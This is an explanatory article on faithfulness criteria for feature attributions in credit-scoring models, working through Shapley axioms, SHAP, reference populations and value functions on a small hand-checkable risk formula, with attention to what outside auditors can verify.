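# Faithfulness criteria for feature attribution, and how outside auditors can check attribution reports

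## What is a feature attribution, and when is it faithful?

A feature attribution is a list of numbers that divides one output of a model among the model's inputs. If a lender's model gives an applicant 7 risk points, an attribution might assign 3 of them to a missed payment and none to the applicant's postcode. Attribution belongs to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what trained models do. Companies use it with models that score loan applicants, job candidates or card payments. US law requires lenders to tell people why they refused them, and lenders can draw on attributions to do so. Developers use attributions to find errors, and auditors use them as evidence about a model they did not build. All of them need the attribution to be faithful. Researchers agree that this means it accurately reflects how the model behaves, but they disagree on what that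 requires.

### A scoring model small enough to check by hand

A scoring model takes recorded facts about a person or case, called features, and turns them into a number that somebody uses to make a decision. According to *What is a credit score?*, a guide for borrowers from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, typical features of credit models include bill-paying history, the share of available credit in use, the age of the accounts, and new applications for credit. Most scores that US consumers see run from 300 to 850, and higher is usually better. In models of default risk, a higher number means a greater risk. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, consider a lender that uses a model to predict each applicant's probability of default and declines anyone above a threshold.

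Take a risk score of this second kind, with four features that are each 0 or 1. U is 1 if the applicant uses a high share of the credit limit on their cards. H is 1 if the credit history is short. D is 1 if there is a past delinquency, a debt not paid on time. Z is a postcode flag that the lender records and the formula ignores. The score is

risk score = 4·U·H + 3·D

The applicant has a value of 1 for all four features, scores 7, and is refused. Another applicant, who has a value of 0 for all four, scores 0 and is approved. The numbers are adapted from a credit example in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026).

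The delinquency adds 3 points whatever else is in the file. High card use and a short history add nothing separately, but together they add 4. An effect that appears only when two or more features take certain values together is called an interaction, and interactions cause most of the difficulty in attribution. If the formula were 2·U + 2·H + 3·D, nobody would argue about the attribution, because each feature would get its own term. Nair and colleagues note that the attribution is no longer obvious once a formula contains a product of two features, because the product depends on both and somebody has to decide how to split it.

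An attribution explains a difference, so it needs a reference (also called a baseline or background) to compare with the case being explained. In the example, the reference is the approved applicant, and the attribution explains the 7-point difference between the two people. A reference may also be a row of zeros, the population average, or a sample of real cases. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, Sarpong and Commey (2026) find that every additive method uses a reference, which is sometimes stated and sometimes hidden in a default setting.

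The choice of reference can change which feature ranks highest. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53 percent of the available revolving credit. Compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the applicant's largest disadvantage was the delinquency. Compared with people who had passed despite similar delinquencies, it was the revolving credit. The model and the applicant's file were the same both times. The same thing happens with the small formula. If the lender also approves people whose only problem is a delinquency, and one of them serves as the reference, the gap to explain shrinks from 7 points to 4 and D contributes nothing to it.

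### How much did U matter?

Most methods measure a feature's contribution by removing the feature and recomputing the score. But a formula that multiplies U by H can't be computed without a value for U, so removing a feature requires a convention for what replaces it. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 published methods all rely on simulated removal but carry it out in many different ways. Some substitute zero or another fixed value. Others average the model's output over values found in the data, and a few train a separate model for every set of features.

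A coalition is a set of features that the method treats as present, with the rest absent. The value function, written v, is the rule that gives the model's output when only a coalition's features are present. Sarpong and Commey say that the choice of value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in attributions of the type considered here. The simplest rule uses the applicant's values for the features in the coalition and the reference's values for the others. For the coalition of U and D, the model scores a person with high card use, a delinquency, and the approved applicant's values for everything else, which gives 4·1·0 + 3·1 = 3. Four features make sixteen coalitions. The table below shows the eight without Z, and adding Z to each gives the other eight, with the same scores.

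| Features present | Value (risk points) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| U | 0 |
| H | 0 |
| D | 3 |
| U and H | 4 |
| U and D | 3 |
| H and D | 3 |
| U, H and D | 7 |

The table shows everything the model does between these two people, but how much U mattered depends on which applicant we start from. If we start from the refused applicant and remove U, the score drops from 7 to 3, so U mattered by 4 points. If we start from the approved applicant and add U, the score stays at 0, so by this measure U didn't matter. Covert and colleagues find that several well-known methods, including permutation tests, use the first calculation, and that a technique for choosing which features to train a model on uses the second. Nair and colleagues average the two, which gives U 2 points.

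Each of these lists correctly answers a different question about the same table, and they lead to different explanations. Removal gives U, H, D and Z scores of 4, 4, 3 and 0, which ranks the delinquency (D) below card use (U) and the short history (H). Addition gives 0, 0, 3 and 0, which makes the delinquency the only reason. The averaged scores, 2, 2, 3 and 0, also put the delinquency first, and they are the only ones that add up to 7.

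Removal can miss a penalty entirely, even though it seems to suit a refused applicant, who presumably wants to know what to fix. Suppose the formula added the 4 points whenever the applicant had high card use (U), a short history (H), or both. Removing U from the refused applicant would change nothing, because H would keep the penalty in place, and removing H alone would change nothing either. Removal would therefore attribute the 4 points to neither feature, although adding U to the approved applicant would raise the score by 4. Which single-feature calculation looks sensible depends on the kind of interaction, and someone who cannot see the formula does not know which kind it is.

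### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but not faithful. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

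Suppose the lender reported that the delinquency accounted for 6 of the applicant's points and the short history for 1. This attribution would be unfaithful, because the delinquency moves this score by exactly 3 in every file, so 6 is wrong under any comparison. A loan officer might still accept it, since missed payments are a familiar reason for refusal and the numbers add up. Conversely, if a model did use the postcode flag, an attribution that gave the flag a large number would be faithful, even though people would find it odd.

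Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They extend this to tests of whether explanations help people do their jobs. Their example is a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the highlighted words over the punctuation and make better decisions, even though neither kind of highlight shows how the model reached its answer.

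Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The reviewers saw a model's score either alone or with one of eight versions of the Shapley value, an attribution that extends the averaging above to any number of features. No version made their decisions more accurate, but the explanations did make them more confident. Standard numerical scores for faithfulness also failed to predict which explanations the reviewers found clear. These results are a good reason not to accept a user's satisfaction as proof that an explanation is faithful, though they don't show that the attributions in the study were false, and the faithfulness scores are themselves open to dispute.

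### What do the numbers claim?

Defining faithfulness is harder than separating it from plausibility. No list of four numbers can reproduce the table above by addition, because U and H are each worth 0 alone but 4 together. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation approximates the model and so loses information, and they call for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no. But "U: 2" can't be accurate to any degree until we specify what the 2 measures.

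Whether the averaged list (2 for U, 2 for H, 3 for D and 0 for Z) is correct depends on what the lender means by it. If each number is the drop in the score when that feature alone returns to its reference value, the list is right about D and Z but too low for U and H, where the drop is 4. If each number is the rise in the score when the approved applicant acquires that feature alone, the list is again right about D and Z but too high for U and H. If the numbers are averages over the orders in which the features can be added, the whole list is correct. If the list is advice on which single entry to correct first, it is wrong, because its largest entry is the delinquency, at 3, while correcting the card use would lower the score by 4.

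Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an incompletely specified relation between model and explanation. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of importance numbers does not by itself determine what is being claimed. People can read the list as a forecast of how the model's score will change, as a ranking, or as a selection of the few features that matter. Researchers have based competing formulas for measuring faithfulness on these different readings, and the formulas can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. On this account, the formulas measure different quantities, so better measurement would not make them agree. The choice among them has to be justified by what the explanation is for, what rules govern it, and whom it should serve.

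Suppose the lender in their credit example may name only one reason for the refusal. Under the averaged ranking, that reason is the delinquency. If the credit bureau had recorded the applicant's card use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check that entry, even though correcting it would help most. Shanklin and colleagues count this against the averaged ranking, but they don't recommend removal effects instead, because removal effects don't attribute the either-or penalty described earlier to any feature.

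Jacovi and Goldberg had already made this complaint in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), where they called the requirement "vague and incomplete". They based this on text models built in two parts, in which the first part highlights some words and the second receives only those words and makes the prediction. By the usual standard, this design guarantees that the highlights are faithful, because the second part receives nothing else. But the first part can make the prediction itself and encode it in the pattern of highlighting. For one such model, a separate program given only the positions of the highlighted words in a film review predicted the model's output with a score of 69 percent, where guessing would give 50. As the paper concedes, this doesn't prove that the second part used the pattern, only that the design doesn't rule it out. Jacovi and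 Goldberg would complete the requirement by holding an explanation to what people naturally take it to mean. Shanklin and colleagues also ask what justifies giving it a particular meaning. The natural meaning and the justified one could differ in a refusal notice, since an applicant may read "principal reason" as "the thing to fix" when the lender meant "the largest share".

Many attribution methods come with no testable claim about what their output means. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) objects that several popular methods consist of an algorithm with no separate account of the problem it should solve, so importance is defined as whatever the algorithm outputs. One of its examples is LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple model around the case in question. The original work on LIME does not define which features would be correct to highlight. An attribution defined this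 way can never be wrong, so calling it faithful adds no information.

### The axioms and the outsider

One candidate for the missing claim comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Its axioms are conditions for a fair division. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the total, symmetry requires equal shares for players with equal effects, and the dummy axiom gives nothing to a player who never makes a difference. Researchers differ on whether these axioms, applied to features, supply a claim about the model that could turn out false. Sarpong and Commey lean towards the axioms, arguing that when two methods disagree, which one is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers. Shanklin and colleagues are more reserved. They argue that the properties of a fair division justify a ranking of reasons only if a "reason"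 is defined as a share of the score difference.

The other question is whether anyone outside the company can test the claim once it has been precisely stated. Auditors receive an attribution report, which gives the numbers or the reasons a provider draws from them, and the provider may have an interest in how the report looks. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) gives the example of a company that screens job applications by machine and wants to appear fair. The company controls both the model and the software that explains it, and earlier research had shown that such software can be made to produce the explanations its owner wants. Publishing the model would settle many doubts, but companies tend to regard their models as valuable property.

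How much an auditor can establish depends on what the provider lets them see. There are three main levels:

- Explanation-only access: the auditor sees actual cases with their decisions and explanations, and can submit nothing of their own.
- Query access: the auditor submits inputs of their own choice and reads the scores, without seeing inside the model.
- Access to internals: the auditor can inspect the model itself, which in the running example means reading the formula.

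Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's auditor has the first level of access. This auditor might be a regulator, or a group of applicants pooling their letters with the help of a campaigning organisation. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls the other two levels black-box and white-box access, with degrees of grey-box access between them. It also describes "outside-the-box" access, which can accompany any of these levels and covers documentation, training data and other facts about how the developer built and deployed the system. This access is particularly important for attributions because the reference and the value function are not part of the scoring formula. Even an auditor who can read 4·U·H + 3·D in full cannot tell from it whom the lender compared the applicant with.

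## What do efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom require?

In cooperative game theory, a game consists of a set of players and a function, v, that gives the worth of every coalition. The empty coalition is worth 0. *The Shapley Value*, a chapter of lecture notes (Narahari, 2012), describes a game in which player 1 can obtain 300 by joining with either of two other players, who can obtain nothing without player 1. The rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 gives 200 to player 1 and 50 to each of the others.

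To apply this rule to a scoring model, researchers treat the features as players and define a coalition's worth as the number of points by which its features move the score from the reference score. In the running example, the reference is the approved applicant, who scores 0, so the table in the previous section already lists each coalition's worth.

### Four axioms and one formula

Shapley's result requires linearity as well as the three axioms in the heading. In the statements below, N is the set of all features, n is their number, S is a coalition, and φ(i) is the attribution of feature i.

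- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the whole difference from the reference. The sum of φ(i) over all features equals v(N).
- Symmetry: two features with the same effect in every coalition get the same attribution. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φ(i) = φ(j).
- Dummy: a feature with no effect in any coalition gets zero. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φ(i) = 0.
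- Linearity: the attribution of a sum of models is the sum of their attributions. If v = v₁ + v₂, then φ(i) for v is φ(i) for v₁ plus φ(i) for v₂, and multiplying a game by a constant multiplies its attributions by the same constant.

In the running example, efficiency requires the four numbers to add up to 7. Symmetry requires high card use (U) and a short history (H) to get the same number, because each adds 4 points when the other is present and nothing otherwise. The dummy axiom requires the postcode flag (Z) to get zero.

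Shapley's original three axioms were linearity, symmetry and a "carrier" axiom. As Narahari states it, the carrier axiom requires that any group that includes every influential player divide the whole worth among its members. It combines what later writers call efficiency and the dummy axiom.

Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies all these conditions for every game:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over every coalition S that does not contain i

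Here |S| is the number of features in S, and n! is the number of orders in which n features can be added (3! = 3·2·1 = 6). The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i, meaning the amount it adds when it joins S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore a feature's average marginal contribution over all orders. Z adds nothing wherever it comes, so six orders are enough for the example:

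| Order of adding | U | H | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, H, D | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| U, D, H | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| H, U, D | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| H, D, U | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| D, U, H | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| D, H, U | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Whichever of U and H comes later adds the 4 points, and each comes later in half the orders. The delinquency (D) adds 3 points in every order.

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Applied to a model, this makes each attribution a definite claim about v, which anyone who has the value of v for every coalition can check. But the axioms do not determine how to construct v from the model. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, found that methods which all appeal to Shapley's uniqueness result give significantly different attributions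 for the same input because they construct v differently.

### Why only one rule is left

The proof that no other rule satisfies the axioms is short and shows what linearity contributes. It uses unanimity games, one for each non-empty set of features T. The game on T assigns 1 to every coalition that contains all of T and 0 to every other coalition.

Efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom are enough to determine the attributions in these games. Features outside T have no effect, so the dummy axiom gives them zero. Features inside T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and efficiency makes each share 1 divided by the number of features in T. If the game is worth 4 instead of 1, each share is 4 divided by that number.

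Every game can be written as a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way. The weight on a single feature is its worth alone. The weight on a larger set is the set's worth minus the weights on all the smaller sets inside it. In the running example, the pair U and H has a weight of 4, D has a weight of 3, and every other set has a weight of zero. Under the first three axioms, U and H each get 2 from the pair's weight, and D gets 3.

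We now have attributions for two separate games, but none of the first three axioms connects them to the attribution for the whole score. Linearity does, by requiring the attribution for the sum of the games to equal the sum of their attributions, which gives 2, 2, 3 and 0. The same steps work for any game, so the attribution is always unique.

The weights can be negative. For the previous section's either-or penalty, they are 4 on U, 4 on H and −4 on the pair. U gets its own 4 plus half of the pair's −4, which makes 2, and so does H. The removal calculation attributed this penalty to neither feature, so the Shapley value does better here. But the Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 0, the same as for the lender that penalises only the combination.

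### Three axioms without linearity

Without linearity, the three axioms in the heading allow many reports. In the running example, any list of the form (a, a, 7 − 2a, 0) satisfies all three, because the numbers add up to 7, U and H are equal, and Z gets zero. Setting a to 2 gives the Shapley value. Setting it to 0 gives (0, 0, 7, 0), which attributes all 7 to the delinquency, and setting it to 3.5 gives (3.5, 3.5, 0, 0), which attributes none of it to the delinquency.

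*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a complete rule of this kind. The rule gives zero to features with no effect and divides the total equally among the rest, so in the running example U, H and D would each get 7/3. The table below compares it with other rules that each fail just one of the four axioms.

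| Rule | U | H | D | Z | Axiom it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | none |
| Drop in score when the feature is removed | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | efficiency |
| Marginal contributions in one fixed order (D, U, H, Z) | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | symmetry |
| Equal shares for all features | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 | dummy |
| Equal shares for all features that have an effect | 7/3 | 7/3 | 7/3 | 0 | linearity |

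The second row belongs to a wider family called probabilistic values. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) obtains this family by relaxing efficiency and symmetry. Each member is a weighted average of marginal contributions, with its own set of weights. Removal puts all the weight on the coalition of all other features, and addition puts it all on the empty coalition. The Banzhaf value is also a member and weights every coalition equally. It matches the Shapley value on the running example but not on a penalty that needs three features at once. If U, H and D together were worth 4 points and anything less were worth nothing, each would get a Banzhaf value of 1, leaving one point unassigned.

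Whether to require linearity is therefore an important choice, and game theorists have had doubts about the axiom. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls it mathematically convenient but "not nearly so innocent as the other two". They note that the sum of two games is not especially meaningful. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, defend the axiom for models. They describe attribution as a kind of forced linearization and argue that it should at least preserve any linear structure the model already has. Many models have such structure. A random forest, for example, averages the predictions of many decision trees, so its attributions should be the averages of the trees' attributions.

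Kumar and colleagues concede much of this. If the score were 2·U + 2·H + 3·D, their equal-shares rule would still give each feature 7/3, although the features clearly contribute 2, 2 and 3. They accept that a game-based method seems to need the axiom to give meaningful numbers for additive models. The case for the axiom is weaker when the model is not a sum, because the uniqueness proof applies linearity to pieces that may not correspond to anything in the model. For example, the either-or penalty is one rule worth 4 points, but the proof splits it into two penalties of 4 and a rebate of 4.

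### Does a stronger dummy axiom help?

Game theorists often use a stronger dummy axiom, under which any player who adds the same amount to every coalition receives that amount, even if it isn't zero. D always adds 3, so the axiom gives it 3. Symmetry then divides the remaining 4 points equally, which yields the Shapley value without linearity.

This works only because D takes no part in any interaction. Suppose the lender used a different formula:

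risk score = 4·U·H + 2·U·D

High card use now adds 4 points if the history is short and 2 if there is a delinquency, so the refused applicant scores 6. U adds 0, 2, 4 or 6, depending on which other features are present. H adds 4 and D adds 2 if U is present, and otherwise they add nothing. No two of these features are interchangeable, and none of them adds a constant amount. The three axioms therefore require only zero for Z and, by efficiency, that the numbers for U, H and D add up to 6. Both 0, 0, 6 and −10, 8, 8 pass, although the delinquency never moves this score by more than 2 points.

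With linearity, the answer is again unique. The first term gives 2 each to U and H, and the second gives 1 each to U and D, so the Shapley value is 3 for U, 2 for H and 1 for D.

Real scoring models probably resemble this second formula more than the first. In a model with many features and complicated interactions, two features rarely have exactly the same effect in every coalition, and a feature the model uses rarely adds a constant amount. Symmetry and the dummy axiom then apply to few features or none, so an auditor who checks a report against the three axioms is mostly checking its total.

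### What one report can show

All four axioms are conditions on a method, which is a rule that produces an attribution for every game. A single report can show that a method violates them. The unfaithful report in the previous section gave 6 points to the delinquency (D) and 1 to the short history (H). It fails symmetry because it gives H 1 point and U none. A provider could fix this by reporting 0.5 for U, 0.5 for H and 6 for D. The new report would satisfy all three axioms but still give the delinquency twice its actual effect.

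A single report is also not enough to confirm that a method satisfies the axioms. A provider that reports 2, 2, 3 and 0 might be using the Shapley value, or another method that gives the same numbers for this applicant but different ones for the next. An auditor who knows v for every coalition can calculate the Shapley value and compare it with the reported numbers. The number of queries this takes depends on the number of features.

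The games compared need not include other lenders' models. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) proves that applying the axioms to a single game's subgames, and to their sums and differences, is enough to determine that game's value. A subgame keeps only some of the players, which for a scoring model means holding the other features at their reference values. In the second formula, holding D at zero leaves 4·U·H, and holding H at zero leaves 2·U·D. The three axioms determine the attributions for both, and additivity, the part of linearity that concerns sums, combines them into 3, 2 and 1. An auditor could in principle ask a provider for attributions of these restricted scores and check whether they add up to the attribution of the full score.

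Restricting the class of games can also destroy uniqueness. *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* shows that Shapley's axioms do not fix a single rule for simple games, in which every coalition is worth either 0 or 1, when adding a player never lowers the worth. A variant of one axiom restores the result. Additivity has less to apply to in this class because the sum of two such games can be worth 2, which takes it outside the class. A yes-or-no lending decision has this form if each adverse feature can only make refusal more likely. A provider that explains only decisions of this kind can't rely on the original uniqueness theorem.

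### The missing symmetry axiom in SHAP

SHAP is a family of methods and software that compute or estimate Shapley values for model outputs. Lundberg and Lee introduced it in 2017 with their own version of the uniqueness theorem, which replaced the classical axioms with three properties. Local accuracy is the same as efficiency. Missingness requires that a feature absent from the explained case get zero attribution. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution stays the same or grows in every coalition, the feature's attribution must not fall. They claimed that only the Shapley value satisfies all three properties and that these properties make symmetry redundant.

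Sundararajan and Najmi showed that this is incorrect. Their counterexample is a model that multiplies three features, x₁·x₂·x₃, evaluated where all three equal 1. Each feature is very rarely 1, so this case is in effect compared with one where all three are 0. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/3. Another method always adds the features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ and credits each with the change in output when it is added. The first two change nothing and the third adds 1, so the attributions are 0, 0 and 1.

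The fixed-order method has all three properties. Its attributions add up to the total because each step starts where the last one ended, and a missing feature adds nothing. It is consistent because each attribution is a feature's marginal contribution to a single coalition, so a change to the model that doesn't lower the feature's contribution to any coalition can't lower its attribution. The method fails only symmetry, since it gives three identical features different attributions.

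In the running example, a lender free to choose the order could decide whether the card use or the short history gets the 4 points. Restoring symmetry as an axiom rules this out. The error is in the claim about what the three properties prove about a method, and it doesn't affect exact Shapley values, which satisfy symmetry anyway. Sarpong and Commey still give the theorem with the three properties and no symmetry axiom in their 2026 survey.

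### Fair shares and accurate descriptions

It isn't obvious why the four axioms, which are rules for dividing a gain, should define an accurate description of a model. Players in a game have claims on what they produce together, so it is unfair to pay one more than another who contributed equally. Features have no such claims, so giving too small a number to a feature such as a short credit history is inaccurate but not unfair to the feature.

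Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, examine the axioms from a statistical perspective. They study global importance, or how much a feature matters for prediction across a whole population, but several of their objections also apply to single cases. They ask why the axioms should refer to every subset of features when most subsets make poor models, and they see no reason to expect importance to add up when features interact. They also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, and whether a feature with ten times the Shapley value of another is ten times as important. They prefer LOCO ("leave out covariates"), the increase in prediction error when a feature is dropped, because its meaning is clear.

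For a single case, 7.2 is the average of marginal contributions over all orders. Kumar and colleagues point out that each marginal contribution answers a separate question of the form "why this rather than that?". People who ask for explanations usually care about some of these contrasts more than others, so it is not clear that averaging all of them gives a sensible summary.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that multiplies independent features, each of which averages zero. The Shapley value then gives every feature an equal share of the output, whatever the feature's value. If three features have values of 10, 1 and 0.5, the output is 5 and each gets 5/3. Yet raising the first by one unit increases the output only to 5.5, while raising the third by one unit increases it to 15. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are as uninformative here as their own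 equal-shares rule is for additive models. This counts against using Shapley values to predict the effect of changes. It doesn't show that they are wrong as averages, because returning any one of the three features to zero would reduce the output to zero.

Another of their examples has only one feature, x, and the output is 2 − (x − 1)². A person for whom x is 1 gets an output of 2, compared with a population average of 0. Efficiency alone requires an attribution of 2, so every method that satisfies it gives the same result. The positive attribution might encourage this person to raise x to get a higher output, but any change to x would lower the output.

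A zero can also mislead. The dummy axiom gives zero to every feature that has no effect, but a feature that has an effect can get zero too. Suppose high card use adds 2 points to a score, and the combination of high card use and a short history subtracts 4. High card use then adds 2 points when it comes first and subtracts 2 when it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 0. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can be zero for features that are relevant to a prediction and non-zero for features that are irrelevant to it. The second finding is consistent with the dummy axiom, which covers only features with no effect in any coalition. A feature can be irrelevant to one prediction and still have an effect in some of the coalitions that go into the average.

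### Rival axioms

Verdinelli and Wasserman propose three axioms for global importance. The first requires a feature's importance to be zero if and only if the best prediction of the outcome does not depend on that feature. The second requires that a feature's importance not depend on its correlation with other features. The third requires a feature's importance in a linear model to equal its squared coefficient. They acknowledge that the third is debatable but say their main points don't depend on it. Shapley values fail the first two axioms.

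Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, dispute the second. For example, the number of rooms in a house and its floor area give overlapping information about its price. Someone who wants to know what each adds beyond the other will want to discount both, while someone interested in how useful each is for prediction may not. Reyero Lobo and colleagues instead propose a single "minimal axiom", under which a feature has zero importance if, and only if, it provides no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. Shapley values fail this axiom too. In a simulation with two correlated features, only one of which affected the outcome, they gave importance to both.

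These disagreements weaken the argument that a method is accurate because it satisfies a set of axioms. Each list of axioms describes what its authors want from an importance measure, and the only method that satisfies one list can fail another. The newer axioms also concern the relation between features and real outcomes, so someone explaining a single score would have to adapt them before using them to judge an attribution report.

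### Does anyone have to split the interaction?

The best defence of the Shapley value is that its critics also have to choose how to divide a joint effect. Sundararajan and Najmi regard efficiency as "part of the framing of the attribution problem", because the aim is to divide the whole difference among the features. Anyone who accepts that aim has to divide the 4 points that U and H produce together, and nothing in the formula favours one over the other. An equal split is at least a rule that the provider cannot adjust to suit itself. Sarpong and Commey note that every attribution method makes assumptions, so rejecting Shapley's assumptions means adopting others.

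This defence works only if each feature must get its own number. Otherwise, the provider can report 4 points for high card use and a short history together, and 3 for the delinquency, without splitting the interaction. Sarpong and Commey describe the Shapley–Taylor interaction index, an extension of the Shapley value that assigns numbers to groups of features in this way. Unlike four separate numbers, such a list reproduces the running example's entire table of coalitions and distinguishes the lender that penalises the combination from the one that penalises either problem.

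However, a complete list can be long, because it has one entry for every non-empty coalition. That means up to 15 entries for four features and more than a million for twenty. Limiting the groups to pairs shortens the list, but then the provider has to divide any effect that needs three or more features among the pairs, which brings back the problem of splitting an interaction.

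## How do the reference and correlated features change an attribution?

The axioms in the previous section apply to the value function v, not to the model. One model therefore has many Shapley values, one for each way of constructing v, and all of them satisfy the axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness theorem is therefore meaningless as a reason for choosing any one of them.

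### Three value functions

Let f be the model, x the case to explain, and S the coalition of features that count as present. The three main value functions differ in how they treat the rest of the file:

- Single reference: v(S) = f(x on S, r elsewhere) − f(r). Here r is one chosen case, such as the approved applicant in the running example.
- Marginal, or interventional: v(S) = E[f(x on S, R elsewhere)] − E[f(R)]. R is a case drawn at random from a reference population, and E is the average over such draws.
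- Conditional, or observational: v(S) = E[f(R) | R = x on S] − E[f(R)]. The first average covers only the people who match x on every feature in S.

Suppose the delinquency is the only feature present. The marginal version gives everyone in the population a delinquency, leaves the rest of their files unchanged, and averages the scores. The conditional version averages the scores of the people who really have a delinquency. If those people also tend to use more of their credit limits, this raises their average score, and the conditional version attributes that increase to the delinquency. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

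### Changing the reference population

Merrick and Taly proved that marginal attributions equal the average of the single-reference attributions over everyone in the reference population, which makes them easy to calculate by hand for a small model. The table below applies this result to the refused applicant, who scores 7 under 4·U·H + 3·D. A "clean" file has no adverse features.

| Reference population | U | H | D | Total |
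|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| One quarter clean, three quarters with only a short history | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 7 |
| Half clean, half with only a delinquency | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

Everyone in the first two populations scores 0, so the gap to explain is 7 points in both, but the main reason for the refusal changes from the delinquency (D) in the first to high card use (U) in the second. People in the second population share the applicant's short history (H), so the applicant differs from them only in card use and the delinquency, and card use accounts for all 4 points of the interaction. In the third population, half the people share the applicant's delinquency, and D's attribution drops below those of U and H.

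Merrick and Taly found similar shifts in models trained on real data. One model predicted a default risk of 0.28 for a high-income borrower whose loan application it rejected. When the reference was all applicants, the borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. When the reference was accepted applicants only, these attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution in both cases, at 0.10 and 0.11.

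In another model, which predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, changing the reference changed the top feature. Against the real population, marital status had the largest effect on one person's low score, at −0.10. Merrick and Taly then drew reference values evenly from the whole range of each feature, as one published method does, and capital gains had the largest effect, at −0.79. Like over 90 percent of the people in the data, this person had no capital gains, but the even draws had created a reference population in which almost everyone had some.

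Averaging over a population can also hide large effects that cancel out. For one prediction by Merrick and Taly's model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average attribution close to zero. But in over 60 percent of the single-reference comparisons, it had the largest attribution of any feature, sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

Two features can get different attributions even when the score formula treats them identically. Suppose the score is 2·U + 2·H, and 20 percent of the population has high card use (U) while 60 percent has a short history (H). An applicant with both gets 1.6 for U and 0.8 for H. Sundararajan and Najmi count such results as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, see no problem, because the rarer value is further from the average and so explains more of the applicant's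 distance from it. Symmetry does hold for v, because U and H have different effects on v and so don't have to get equal attributions.

Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a refused applicant may want a reference of the same age, which gives age an attribution of zero and leaves only features the applicant can change. But a lender could remove an embarrassing feature from its report in the same way. The law is also relevant to which comparison suits a credit refusal. An auditor who doesn't know the reference cannot recompute the attributions.

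### Credit for a feature the model never reads

When features are correlated, the marginal and conditional versions can disagree about whether a feature contributed at all. Suppose the score is just 3·D. The lender still records the postcode flag (Z), which the formula ignores but which always equals D in this population. Each is 1 for half the people, so the average score is 1.5. An applicant with D = 1 and Z = 1 scores 3, leaving a difference of 1.5 to explain.

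| Features present | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Z | 0 | 1.5 |
| D and Z | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The two columns differ only where Z is present alone. In the marginal version, setting everyone's flag to 1 changes no scores, so Z alone adds nothing. In the conditional version, the people whose flag is 1 all have a delinquency, so their average score is 3, which is 1.5 above the population average. The marginal Shapley values are therefore 1.5 for D and 0 for Z. The conditional values are 0.75 each, because whichever feature comes first adds 1.5 and the other adds nothing.

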